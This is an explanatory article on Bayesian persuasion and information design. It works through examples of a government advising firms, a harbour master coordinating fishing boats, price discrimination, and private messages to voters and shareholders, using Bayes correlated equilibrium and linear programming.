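# Private Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design

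## What is Bayesian persuasion, and how can a sender gain from it?

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economics and game theory that studies how one party, the sender, can influence the decisions of another, the receiver, by choosing what information the receiver sees before acting. The sender cannot pay, threaten or command the receiver. She also cannot fool the receiver, who knows how she produces the information and what she hopes to achieve with it, and who correctly updates beliefs using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

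*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the standard model, which has one sender and one receiver. The wider field, information design, allows for several receivers who may affect one another. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) compares information design with mechanism design, the study of how to set rules for auctions and similar institutions. An information designer chooses what people know in a game whose rules are fixed, while a mechanism designer chooses the rules and takes people's information as given. In private Bayesian persuasion, the sender can tell each receiver something different.

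A small example shows that a sender can gain even when the receiver understands her motives, and how much she gains.

### A government, a firm and an investment

*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) gives this example, adapted from Kamenica and Gentzkow. A firm must decide whether to invest in a project without knowing if it is good or bad. This unknown fact, which affects the firm's payoff, is called the state. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays −1 in the bad state and *x* in the good state, where *x* is between 0 and 1. Here, *x* = 0.55. The firm's prior, the probabilities it assigns to the states before learning anything, is one half for each. Based on the prior alone, investing has an expected payoff of ½ × 0.55 − ½ × 1 = −0.225, so the firm stays out.

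The sender is a government that wants the firm to invest whatever the state is. It can't offer money, but it can set up an assessment of the project and decide how the assessment works. That decision is its signalling policy, a rule giving the probability of each signal in each state. The government announces the policy before anyone knows the state. The firm then sees the signal, works out its posterior (the probability it now assigns to each state) and acts.

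A signal could take any form, from a letter grade to a long technical report, but each one leads the firm either to invest or to stay out. The government loses nothing by merging all the signals that lead to investment into one recommendation, "invest", and all the others into "stay out", because a firm that would invest after each of the merged signals will also invest when it knows only that one of them occurred. A policy can therefore be described by two numbers, the probability *g* of recommending investment in the good state and the probability *b* of recommending it in the bad state.

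When will the firm follow the advice to invest? By Bayes' rule, after that advice it gives the good state the probability

½*g* / (½*g* + ½*b*) = *g* / (*g* + *b*).

Its expected payoff from investing is then (*gx* − *b*) / (*g* + *b*), and staying out would pay 0. So it obeys if and only if

*b* ≤ *gx*.

This is the obedience condition, and it requires the firm's posterior probability of the good state to be at least 1/(1 + *x*), which is about 0.645 here. The advice to stay out must meet a similar condition, but it always does, because the firm would stay out without any advice.

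The government wants both numbers as large as possible. Raising *g* to 1 also loosens the condition on *b*, so the government always recommends investment when the state is good. It then raises *b* until the condition binds, at *b* = *x* = 0.55. With 200 such projects, half of them good, the government recommends all 100 good ones and 55 of the 100 bad ones, without letting the firm see which are which. A firm that follows every recommendation makes 155 investments, gaining 100 × 0.55 = 55 on the good ones and losing 55 on the bad ones.

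| Policy | Recommends investing, good state | Recommends investing, bad state | Chance of investment | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | never | never | 0 | 0 |
| Full information | always | never | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Best for the government | always | with probability 0.55 | 0.775 | 0 |

The firm's expected payoff is the same as it would be with no information. The advice to stay out proves that the project is bad, but the government also recommends investing in a bad project often enough that following the advice to invest gains the firm nothing on average. Honest information would have been worth 0.275 to the firm, and the expected losses from bad investments cancel all of it.

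Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent firm breaks the tie in the sender's favour. Little depends on this assumption. If the government recommends bad projects with probability 0.54 instead of 0.55, the firm strictly prefers to follow the recommendation and still invests 77 percent of the time.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge, who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prior probability of guilt is 30 percent, so a fully revealing investigation would lead to convictions 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of the time, even though she knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent.

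The two solutions share two features that hold fairly generally. First, when the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that this action is right. The firm never passes up a good project, because a government that sometimes advised against good projects could recommend them instead, which would also make its recommendations more credible. Second, when the receiver does what the sender wants, it is only just willing to. If the firm were more than just willing to follow a recommendation, the government could recommend a few more bad projects and the firm would still go along.

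A sender whose interests are closer to the receiver's does not always reveal more information. If *x* rises to 0.9, the firm is more willing to invest, so the government recommends 90 percent of bad projects and its advice conveys very little.

### What a sender can do to beliefs

The government cannot make the firm believe whatever it likes, because under any policy the firm's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior. A receiver who knows the policy cannot expect, before the signal arrives, that the signal will raise its belief on average. Under the government's best policy, the firm's posterior on the good state is 0.645 with probability 0.775 and 0 with probability 0.225, which averages to the prior of 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only constraint on the sender, so for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some policy produces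 it. The probability of a signal in a given state is the posterior on that state after the signal, multiplied by how often the signal occurs and divided by the prior on that state. For the advice to invest in the bad state, this gives 0.355 × 0.775 / 0.5 = 0.55, as before.

This means we can find the best policy with a graph, using a method called concavification. Put the firm's belief in the good state on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the government's payoff at that belief on the vertical axis. The graph is a step, with height 0 for beliefs below 0.645, where the firm stays out, and height 1 from there on. A policy that splits the firm's belief between two points gives the government a weighted average of the payoffs at those points, which lies on the straight line joining them, directly above the prior. The government's best payoff at any prior is therefore the height there of the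 lowest concave curve (one that never bends upward) that is nowhere below the graph. This curve, called the concavification of the graph, rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.645, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.5, its height is 0.5 / 0.645 = 0.775. The sender gains from persuasion exactly when the curve is above the original graph at the prior, which here is true for every prior strictly between 0 and 0.645.

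Kamenica recounts that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the technique in the 1960s, before the field existed. They were working for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on whether American negotiating strategy might reveal facts about the American arsenal. The technique gives a solution that can be read off a graph only when there are two or three states of the world. With more states, it mostly yields general properties of the solution.

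Sometimes the sender does best by revealing everything or nothing. If her payoff is a concave function of the receiver's belief, revealing information cannot raise her expected payoff, so she should reveal nothing. If it is convex, she should reveal everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a lobbyist who can commission a study for a politician, who will then set policy at the level the evidence suggests is best for society. The lobbyist's favourite policy is a weighted average of the socially best level and a fixed target. The lobbyist should commission a fully revealing study if the weight on the socially best level is above one half, and no study if it is below. This choice does not depend on how extreme the fixed target is, because no study can change the average loss the target causes.

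But when the receiver has only a few actions to choose from, as the firm does, the sender gains from persuasion at almost every prior, as long as she could learn something she would rather share than have the receiver act on the prior alone.

### Commitment

All of this depends on commitment, the assumption that the sender fixes her policy before the state is known and cannot depart from it afterwards. She never needs to know the state herself. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a doctor who chooses the precision of a diagnostic test without knowing the patient's condition. But the receiver must know the policy and be able to trust that the signal came from it.

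This is close to the truth in some settings. Kamenica gives the example of schools, which may know each student's ability but grade by a publicly known scheme, and can improve their students' job prospects by keeping the grades coarse. Researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients if they want a leading medical journal to consider it. American law requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused, and they will volunteer the evidence that doesn't.

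In cheap talk, by contrast, the sender learns the state first and can then say anything without penalty. A government in that position would recommend every bad project, the firm would ignore it, and the chance of investment would fall from 0.775 to 0. The general formula in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020), which covers senders whose wishes do not depend on the state, also gives 0 here. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that, outside knife-edge cases, commitment benefits the sender exactly when her best policy involves randomising, as the government's does when it recommends some bad projects and not others.

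Commitment is a strong assumption, but even when it fails, the theory gives an upper bound on what the sender can achieve. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender with commitment does at least as well as she would in any other communication game with the same payoffs, so the government could achieve no more than 0.775 by communicating with the firm under any rules.

### Several receivers

With more than one receiver, the sender also has to decide who hears what. A public signal is one that all receivers see and know the others see. A private signal is one that only a single receiver sees, though the sender may correlate the signals she sends to different receivers. Most work assumes either that the sender can speak to each receiver separately or that she can speak to none of them separately, according to Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021) in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*.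 Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, make the first assumption, and their sender commits to a policy that gives every receiver its own signal. According to *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), public signals are the more realistic assumption for large groups such as electorates, where separate channels would be impractical, and for receivers who pass on what they hear.

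From here on, a signal is private if only the receiver it is sent to sees it. This is different from private information that a receiver already has, and the receivers may have no such information. Suppose the firm runs its own test of the project, which is right 70 percent of the time, and the government can see the result and adjust its advice. The highest achievable chance of investment drops from 0.775 to about 0.73, because an informed firm is harder to persuade. (A test that is right only 60 percent of the time changes nothing, since the firm would stay out whatever the result.) If the government cannot see the result, it may have to ask the firm, which may lie. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) studies a problem of this kind, but it uses "private persuasion" for a sender who tailors her disclosure to what a single receiver reports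 about itself.

Some problems with several receivers are no harder than the one-firm case. If the sender can use only public signals, all receivers share one posterior and the earlier method applies. She can also solve the one-firm problem once for each receiver if she can speak to each separately, no receiver cares what the others do, and her own payoff is a sum over receivers. Outside these cases, a receiver's belief about the state no longer determines what she does, because her choice also depends on what she thinks the other receivers know. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's auction example, a bidder with a given belief about the object may bid differently if she thinks her rivals are well informed than if she thinks they know nothing.

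If there is a second firm identical to the first, the government can recommend investment to both in the good state and, in the bad state, either draw one lottery with a 0.55 chance of "invest" and send both firms the result, or draw a separate lottery with the same odds for each. Each firm hears "invest" with probability 0.775 under either rule and draws the same conclusion about the project. But a firm that hears "invest" knows that the other has heard it too under the single lottery, while under separate lotteries it gives this a probability of only about 84 percent. The chance that both firms invest is 77.5 percent under the single lottery and about 65 percent under separate ones. If each firm's profit depends on whether the other invests, its obedience condition depends on what it infers about the other's advice. The government then has to look for a rule that both firms find it best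 to obey, which Bergemann and Morris call a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

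## What can a sender make several agents do by informing them?

To find rules that several receivers will all obey, Bergemann and Morris first separate the basic game from the information structure. The basic game consists of the players, each player's possible actions, the possible states (all finite in number), a shared prior, and each player's payoff, which can depend on the state and everyone's actions. The information structure describes what each player learns privately before the sender intervenes, which may be nothing. The sender can add to this information but cannot take any of it away.

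The sender first commits to a rule for sending messages. The state is then drawn at random, and the players learn whatever they would have learned without her. She sends the messages according to the rule, and each player sees only his own. A public signal is the special case in which everyone always receives the same message. The players then act simultaneously and receive their payoffs.

A decision rule σ is a rule of this kind whose messages are recommended actions. In every state θ, it gives a probability σ(*a* | θ) to every action profile *a*, a list with one action for each player. For the two firms, it must specify how often, in the bad state, the government tells both to invest, only the first, only the second, or neither. Specifying each firm's own chance of hearing "invest" would not be enough, since one shared lottery and two separate lotteries can give each firm the same chance.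 If players have their own information and the sender can see it, σ can depend on that too, but the formulas below assume that the players start with only the prior.

### Obedience

A player who hears the recommendation *aᵢ* must do at least as well by following it as by switching to any other action *aᵢ′*, assuming that the others follow theirs:

Σ ψ(θ) σ(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ* | θ) *uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, θ) ≥ Σ ψ(θ) σ(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ* | θ) *uᵢ*(*aᵢ′*, *a₋ᵢ*, θ).

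Here ψ(θ) is the prior probability of state θ, *a₋ᵢ* is the list of recommendations to everyone except player *i*, and *uᵢ* is player *i*'s payoff. Both sums run over all states and all lists *a₋ᵢ*. The product ψ(θ)σ(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ* | θ) is the probability that the state is θ and the sender recommends the profile (*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*).

The two sides differ only in player *i*'s own action. Both use the same weights, because a player who disobeys has still learned what the recommendation revealed. Dividing the weights by the total probability of hearing *aᵢ* would turn them into posterior probabilities, but the divisor is the same on both sides, so we can leave it out. For the single firm, the inequality for "invest" becomes ½*gx* − ½*b* ≥ 0, which is the earlier condition *b* ≤ *gx*.

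A Bayes correlated equilibrium, or BCE, is a decision rule that satisfies this inequality for every player, every recommendation and every alternative action.

An example with no uncertainty about the state shows the effect of having other players. Two boats share a bay, and each can fish lightly or heavily. If both fish lightly, each earns 6. If only one fishes heavily, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both fish heavily, the stock collapses and neither earns anything. With probability ½, a harbour master tells both skippers to fish lightly. With probability ¼, the harbour master tells the first to fish heavily and the second to fish lightly, and with probability ¼ the reverse. Each skipper hears only his own instruction.

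A skipper who hears "heavily" knows that the other has heard "lightly", so he earns 7 by obeying and would earn 6 by disobeying. A skipper who hears "lightly" knows that the other has heard the same with probability ⅔. Obeying earns him ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 2, or about 4.67, and disobeying also earns him ⅔ × 7 + ⅓ × 0, or about 4.67. Neither skipper therefore gains by disobeying if the other obeys, and each boat earns 5.25 on average when both obey.

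This rule works only if the instructions stay private. A skipper who knew that both had been told to fish lightly would fish heavily and earn 7 instead of 6. With public signals alone, the boats could average at most about 4.67 each.

### Why recommendations are enough

The harbour master could also publish forecasts, or give each skipper a sealed report on what the other had read, but he could achieve nothing this way that he could not achieve with obedient recommendations. Bergemann and Morris (2016) proved the general result in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*. A joint distribution of states and actions can arise in equilibrium under some signalling policy if and only if it comes from a BCE. "Equilibrium" here means Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which each player's plan for responding to his signals is a best response to the others' plans.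 Such results are called revelation principles.

Oyama (2023), in the lecture notes *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, writes out the proof in both directions. The first direction merges signals, as in the one-firm case. It starts with any policy and any equilibrium of the game that follows, and replaces all the signals after which a player takes a given action with a single message naming that action. His expected gain from obeying the message, compared with any alternative, is a weighted average of his gains after the separate signals. None of those gains was negative, because he was playing a best response, so he obeys. Doing this for every player and every action gives an obedient decision rule that produces each combination of actions as often as the original policy did in each state.

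Conversely, given an obedient decision rule, the sender can use the recommendations themselves as signals. If everyone else follows their recommendations, the obedience inequality implies that each player does best by following theirs, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to follow them.

Relabelling preserves enough information even with several players. A detailed signal can tell a player what the others know and what they think he knows, but this affects his choice only by helping him predict what they will do. His payoff depends on their actions, not their beliefs, and the decision rule already specifies how their actions vary with his recommendation and with the state.

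Working with decision rules makes the problem manageable, because a decision rule for a finite game is a finite list of probabilities. The graphical method for one receiver needs only the receiver's belief about the state. Its extension to several players, by Laurent Mathevet, Jacopo Perego and Ina Taneva, has to track each player's beliefs about the others' beliefs, their beliefs about those, and so on without end.

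### The linear programme

Suppose the sender attaches the value *v*(*a*, θ) to profile *a* in state θ. Her expected payoff is the sum of ψ(θ)σ(*a* | θ)*v*(*a*, θ) over all profiles and states. This sum is linear in the unknowns, the probabilities σ(*a* | θ), because each is multiplied only by known numbers. The obedience inequalities are also linear, now that the divisor from Bayes' rule has gone. The only other constraints are that the probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1 in each state. The sender therefore maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves routinely.

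The harbour master's rule solves a small linear program. Suppose he recommends light fishing to both boats with probability *q* and splits the rest equally between the two profiles in which only one boat fishes lightly. The boats then earn 12*q* + 9(1 − *q*) in total, which rises with *q*. A skipper who hears "lightly" obeys if 6*q* + 2 × ½(1 − *q*) ≥ 7*q*, which requires *q* ≤ ½, so the best choice is *q* = ½.

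The number of unknowns in the programme grows quickly with the size of the group. With two states and two actions per player, a programme for two firms has 8 unknowns and 4 obedience inequalities. A programme for twenty firms has more than two million unknowns but only 40 inequalities.

Bergemann and Morris recommend finding all the obedient decision rules first, and only then considering what the sender wants. For the single firm, we can plot *b*, the probability of recommending a bad project, on the horizontal axis and *g*, the probability of recommending a good one, on the vertical axis. The obedient rules fill a triangle whose corners are the three policies from the earlier table: no information at (0, 0), full information at (0, 1) and the government's best policy at (0.55, 1).

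The government's aims do not change the triangle. A linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner, so one of these three policies is best whatever values the government places on investment in the two states. For example, a government that wants only good investments should reveal everything, and one that wants no investment should reveal nothing.

Linear programming also gives short proofs that a sender cannot do better. Adding *g* to both sides of *b* ≤ *gx* gives *g* + *b* ≤ *g*(1 + *x*), which is at most 1 + *x*. The chance of investment is half of *g* + *b*, so no policy can raise it above ½ × 1.55 = 0.775.

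### Older theories as special cases

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, argue that this framework unites several lines of research that had developed separately. These lines of research differ in the number of players and in whether the sender knows anything the players do not.

If there is only one possible state, as in the fishing example, θ drops out of the obedience inequality, leaving the definition of correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974. He showed that correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can arise when, before they act, players observe extra signals that don't affect their payoffs.

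With one receiver and several states, there are no other players to receive recommendations, and the problem is Bayesian persuasion as Kamenica and Gentzkow formulated it.

Roger Myerson's theory of communication in games covers several players who each know part of what matters, and a mediator who knows only what they tell her and recommends an action to each. If she cannot verify their reports, the players must be willing both to tell her the truth and to follow her recommendations. A player might also misreport and then use the recommendation he gets back to choose some other action. A rule for making recommendations can deter lying alone and disobedience alone and still fail to deter this double deviation.

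These extra conditions can rule out communication altogether. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) study firms that set prices and could report private information to a mediator, which then recommends prices. One motivating case is RealPage, whose software combined competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. In their model, a mediator can achieve nothing when each firm's private information is about its own costs. Every firm gains when its rivals charge more, but a low-cost firm gains most because it has the largest margin. To get truthful reports, the mediator would have to reward reports of low cost with higher prices from rivals. But a low-cost firm wants to charge less, and rivals that learn of this want to charge less too.

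If the private information is about demand, the mediator can achieve something only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Dai and Merotto also find that a mediator who has to ask the firms for their information achieves strictly less than one who sees it directly, whenever sharing information could raise the players' total payoff.

Information design in general allows several players, and the sender's messages can depend on facts that no player knows. Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) is therefore more permissive than any of the "five legitimate definitions" of correlated equilibrium under uncertainty that Françoise Forges catalogued in 1993, all of which limit the mediator to what the players jointly know.

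### When there is no sender

The government and the harbour master are literal senders, real parties who choose what others learn. Bergemann and Morris have mostly used the theory in a second way, which they call metaphorical. In this use, an analyst knows what game people are playing but not what information they have about it, and wants to work out what could happen.

As Bergemann and Morris (2013) point out in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, an analyst can seldom observe what people know, and small differences in their information can greatly change the outcome. The set of Bayes correlated equilibria contains every outcome that some information could produce. To find the highest price or the lowest revenue consistent with the game, the analyst imagines a sender who wants exactly that and solves her problem. The imaginary sender must know the state, because otherwise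 the analyst would miss outcomes that arise when players learn about the state from other sources. Bergemann and Morris concede that such a mediator, who knows what no player knows, would look contrived in a definition of equilibrium proposed for its own sake.

Bergemann and Morris give an example of price discrimination from their work with Benjamin Brooks. A monopolist sells a product that costs nothing to make. Of 180 customers, 60 would pay at most 1, 60 at most 2 and 60 at most 3. If the monopolist knows only these totals, it charges 2 and sells to 120 customers, for a profit of 240. The customers who would have paid 3 save 1 each, so consumers gain 60 in total.

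Now suppose the seller has some data about individual customers, and the analyst does not know what data. Three limits are obvious. Consumers cannot lose overall, because nobody has to buy. The seller cannot earn less than 240, because he can ignore the data. And the two gains together cannot exceed 360, the most the customers would pay in total. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proved that every division of gains within these limits is possible with some data.

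One way of sorting the customers is enough to show how far consumers' gains can vary:

| Group | Would pay 1 | Would pay 2 | Would pay 3 | Most profitable prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 20 | 40 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 20 | 2 or 3 |
| Third | 0 | 30 | 0 | 2 |

The seller knows only which group each customer belongs to. All three prices earn him 120 in the first group, and both 2 and 3 earn him 60 in the second. His total profit is 240 whichever of these prices he picks. If he charges the lowest price listed for each group, everyone buys and consumers gain 120, twice as much as when he had no data, but they gain nothing if he charges the highest. If he knew exactly what each customer would pay, he could earn the whole 360.

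An analyst who knows only the demand for a product therefore cannot predict whether giving the seller more data will help or harm consumers. It would also be hard to find an actual sender who could achieve the best outcome for consumers, because she would have to know what each one was willing to pay, and those who understood her plan would all claim to be willing to pay very little.

*Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (2026) uses the metaphorical approach to calculate the revenue a seller can count on, whatever the bidders know about the object's value.

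An analyst can also try to infer the game from observed behaviour. Bergemann and Morris do this for games in which each player's best action depends linearly on the state and on the average action of the others. Without assumptions about the players' information, the analyst may be unable to tell whether players want to match one another or do the opposite, even with complete data on actions and states.

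### What the framework assumes

Besides commitment, Bergemann and Morris assume, among other things, that the sender can use any policy. Much earlier work allowed only a narrow family of signals, and this restriction can change the conclusions. In 1983 Richard Clarke found that competing firms uncertain about demand would never choose to share what they know. When Bergemann and Morris allowed a wider range of signals, they found that the firms sometimes do best with partial disclosure.

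The analysis also assumes that players can learn without effort. If learning takes effort, players have no reason to learn details that won't affect what they do, and some obedient outcomes may no longer be possible. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) shows that outcomes must then satisfy a condition beyond obedience, which restricts recommendations that lead to different beliefs.

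There is only one sender, so she does not have to worry about what anyone else might disclose. The setting is static, meaning the players act once. If players acted repeatedly, a sender could also use information as a reward, telling them more later if they behave as she wishes now.

The last assumption is that the sender can pick the equilibrium. Obedience makes following the recommendations an equilibrium, but there may be others, and the players could settle on one that is much worse for the sender. With a single receiver, this assumption only affects how the receiver breaks ties.

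## When do private signals work better than public ones?

The two skippers earned more with private instructions than with public ones because each gains from fishing heavily while the other holds back. Other groups follow advice more readily when everyone hears the same thing. Both cases arise in the two-firm investment game once each firm's profit depends on what the other does.

### Two firms that affect each other

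Bergemann and Morris give each firm an extra payoff *e* if both invest, so each gets *x* + *e* in the good state and −1 + *e* in the bad state. A firm that invests alone still gets *x* or −1. Each firm therefore gains more from investing when the other does too if *e* is positive, and less if *e* is negative, perhaps because the firms compete for the same customers. The government wants to maximize the average number of firms that invest and doesn't care whether they invest together.

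As before, let *b* be the probability that a given firm hears "invest" in the bad state. Let *r* be the probability that both firms hear it in that state. For small values of *e*, the government should still recommend every good project to both firms. Obedience then requires

*b* ≤ *x* + *e* + *re*.

Correlation matters only through the last term. If *e* is positive, raising *r* loosens the condition, so the government makes *r* as large as it can. The two firms can't both hear "invest" more often than either one does, so the maximum is *r* = *b*. The firms then always receive the same advice, so the signal is effectively public. Solving *b* = *x* + *e* + *be* gives *b* = (*x* + *e*)/(1 − *e*). With *x* = 0.55 and *e* = 0.1, this is 0.65/0.9, or about 0.722.

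If *e* is negative, raising *r* tightens the condition, so the government avoids telling both firms to invest in a bad project. With *e* = −0.05, it can set *r* = 0, which allows *b* = *x* + *e* = 0.50. Whenever the project is bad, the government tosses a coin to decide which firm to tell to invest, and tells the other to stay out. A firm that hears "invest" can't tell whether the project is good and both firms are investing, or the project is bad and it is investing alone. A public signal would allow only *b* = 0.50/1.05, or about 0.476.

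The table gives the highest possible *b* for three ways of correlating the advice in the bad state.

| Extra payoff *e* | Same advice to both | Separate lotteries | As little overlap as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.722 | 0.699 | 0.688 |
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| −0.05 | 0.476 | 0.488 | 0.500 |

The government can avoid all overlap only if *b* is at most one half. With *e* = −0.01, the best *b* is about 0.539, and the government has to recommend about 8 percent of bad projects to both firms. (Bergemann and Morris print the condition for avoiding overlap with its inequality reversed, which would make one of the probabilities in their solution negative.)

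### Two motives for correlating actions

In these examples, the government correlates the firms' actions only because doing so loosens the obedience conditions. Bergemann and Morris call this an instrumental motive. A sender has an intrinsic motive if her own payoff depends on which actions occur together.

To isolate an intrinsic motive, suppose *e* = 0 and the government wants at least one firm to invest, with no benefit from a second. It can recommend good projects to both firms and toss a coin to decide which firm to recommend a bad one to, as it did when *e* was −0.05. A firm that hears "invest" gives the good state a probability of ⅔ and expects to earn ⅔ × 0.55 − ⅓, or about 0.03, so it invests. At least one firm therefore always invests. With a public signal, whenever one firm is willing to invest the other is too, so the chance of getting an investor is at most 0.775, the same as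 with a single firm.

The coin toss is thus the best policy for two governments with different motives, and the policy alone does not reveal which motive a government has. One government uses it because firms that prefer not to invest alongside others are easier to persuade if they will probably be the only investor. The other uses it because it gains nothing from a second investor.

The two motives can also conflict. If *e* = 0.1, the firms are easier to persuade when they invest together, but a government that needs only one investor should still toss the coin. The firms obey, and at least one always invests, compared with only 86 percent of the time under the best public signal.

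A sender who cares about only one receiver's action can still have an instrumental motive to inform another receiver. Bergemann and Morris describe a model by Mathevet, Perego and Taneva in which a manager wants to influence a worker, and the worker cares what a supervisor does. The manager does not care what the supervisor does, but she informs the supervisor anyway because coordinating the two makes the worker more willing to do what the manager wants.

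A benevolent sender may also hide information. Suppose *e* = 0 but each firm gains 2 whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. This externality, an effect of one receiver's action on another's payoff, doesn't change either firm's decision, because neither can control what the other does. With full information, both firms invest only in good projects, and each earns ½ × 2.55 = 1.275 on average. If the government also recommends 55 percent of bad projects, each firm only breaks even on its own investments but gains 2 from the other's investment 77.5 percent of the time. Each then earns 1.55 on average, more than with full information. This could not happen with a single receiver whose interests the sender shared, because full disclosure would then be best.

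### Voters who go by their own beliefs

In a vote, the same result applies to everyone, so a voter's choice affects her payoff only if it decides that result. A careful voter should therefore consider what signals the others must have received if her vote is decisive. Many models instead assume sincere voting, meaning that she doesn't consider this and votes for whichever option she thinks is better.

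*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) begins with sincere voters. A government wants a three-member committee to ban cars on certain days, and two votes are enough to pass the ban. The prior probability that the ban is beneficial is 30 percent, and a member votes for it if she thinks this probability is at least 50 percent. With a public signal, the problem is the same as the prosecutor's, and the ban passes 60 percent of the time.

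Each member will follow advice to vote for the ban as long as her probability of receiving it when the ban is harmful is at most 3/7. If the government sends this advice to each member independently with probability 3/7 when the ban is harmful, a harmful ban passes only when at least two members receive it, and the overall chance of passing falls to about 58 percent.

Correlated messages raise the probability that the ban passes to 75 percent. When the ban is beneficial, the government tells all three members to support it. When the ban is harmful, the government tells a randomly chosen pair to support it with probability 9/14, and otherwise tells nobody. It messages only a pair because two votes are enough to pass the ban. Each member belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so she is told to support a harmful ban with probability ⅔ × 9/14 = 3/7.

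Private signals have no advantage over public ones if one person's support is always necessary. Kerman and Tenev (2024), in *Information design for weighted voting*, prove that when voters are sincere and share a prior and the same aims, public communication is optimal if and only if someone has a veto. A veto makes public communication optimal because, in the bad state, the proposal can't pass more often than the veto holder is told to support it. With a public signal, the sender can already recommend support as often as possible while keeping the veto holder willing to follow the recommendation.

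Conversely, private signals help the sender when no voter has a veto, because the proposal can then pass without any one voter's support. In the bad state, the sender can tell all voters except one, chosen at random, to support it. With *n* voters, each hears "support" in only (*n* − 1)/*n* of the cases where a bad proposal passes, so the sender can pass bad proposals more often than with a public signal before any voter stops obeying.

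In Kerman and Tenev's example, a chief executive wants shareholders to approve an acquisition. The shareholders initially think it has a 1/3 probability of being profitable, and they vote for it if they think the probability is at least 1/2. Approval requires four of the seven votes.

| Votes held by each shareholder | Chance of approval under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 11/12 |
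| 3, 2, 1, 1 | 8/9 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 2/3 |

In the first company, the chief executive can get an acquisition approved by the largest shareholder and any one of the others, or by the four small shareholders together. She varies which of these groups she tells to approve, so that each shareholder hears "approve" for half of the bad acquisitions, and seven in eight bad acquisitions pass. In the last company, one shareholder has a majority, and private messages work no better than a public one. This benefits the shareholders because they approve fewer bad acquisitions. But more equal votes don't always help the chief executive. If the votes are 2, 2, 2 and 1, the chance of approval is 5/6, lower than with 3, 2, 1 and 1, because the shareholder with one vote can never change the outcome.

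The result also applies to the United Nations Security Council. Its five permanent members can veto substantive resolutions but not procedural ones, so a lobbyist facing sincere voters could gain from private messages only in procedural votes.

### Voters who ask when their vote matters

The 75 percent policy fails if the committee members think about when their votes are decisive. If the ban is beneficial, all three support it, and no single vote changes the result. If it is harmful and passes, exactly two support it, and either of them could stop it. A member who hears "support" therefore knows that her vote matters only when the ban is harmful, so she should vote against it. This is a case of the swing voter's curse, in which a voter is decisive only when she should vote against the option she favours.

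Kerman and colleagues therefore look for the best policy under which sincere voting is also an equilibrium. Unless the vote must be unanimous, the best such policy leaves no voter decisive. With three members and two votes needed, the government has to persuade all three or none, and the chance of passing falls back to 60 percent, the same as with public signals. With five members and three votes needed, it can tell four members to support a harmful ban, and the ban passes 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when sincere voting is simply assumed. These equilibria are somewhat weak, because a member's only reason to follow the advice is that she has nothing to gain by ignoring it.

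A sender can give voters a positive reason to follow its recommendations by making their votes decisive in the good state too. *Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015) studies voters who agree about which option is right in each state but differ in how much evidence they need. In one of their examples, a search committee wants an academic department to hire a candidate whether or not he is good.

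Suppose the department has three members and needs two votes. Each member gains 1 from hiring a good candidate. From hiring a bad one, the first loses 1, the second loses 2 and the third loses 3. Half of all candidates are good. With a public signal, the search committee only has to convince the second member, because the first will then agree too. Out of 16 candidates, it can recommend all 8 good ones and 4 bad ones, for 12 hires. The second member just breaks even, but the first gains 8 and loses only 4, so she would have voted to hire on weaker evidence.

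The best private policy that Chan and colleagues derive makes use of this surplus:

| Members who hear "hire" | Good candidates | Bad candidates |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 5 | 4 |
| Second and third | 3 | 0 |
| First and third | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody | 0 | 3 |

The department now hires 13 candidates. Exactly two members hear "hire" for each of them, so a member's vote is decisive whenever she hears it. The first member supports 5 good and 5 bad candidates, the second 8 good and 4 bad, and the third 3 good and 1 bad, so all three just break even. In effect, the search committee recommends some good candidates to the third member instead of the first, who doesn't need them to break even, so that it can use the third member's vote to pass one more bad candidate.

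This works because no member knows who else has heard "hire". If the second member knew that her partner was the first, she would expect 5 good candidates for every 4 bad ones and would refuse. If the vote had to be unanimous, a decisive member would know that everyone else had heard "hire" too, and private messages would have no advantage over public ones.

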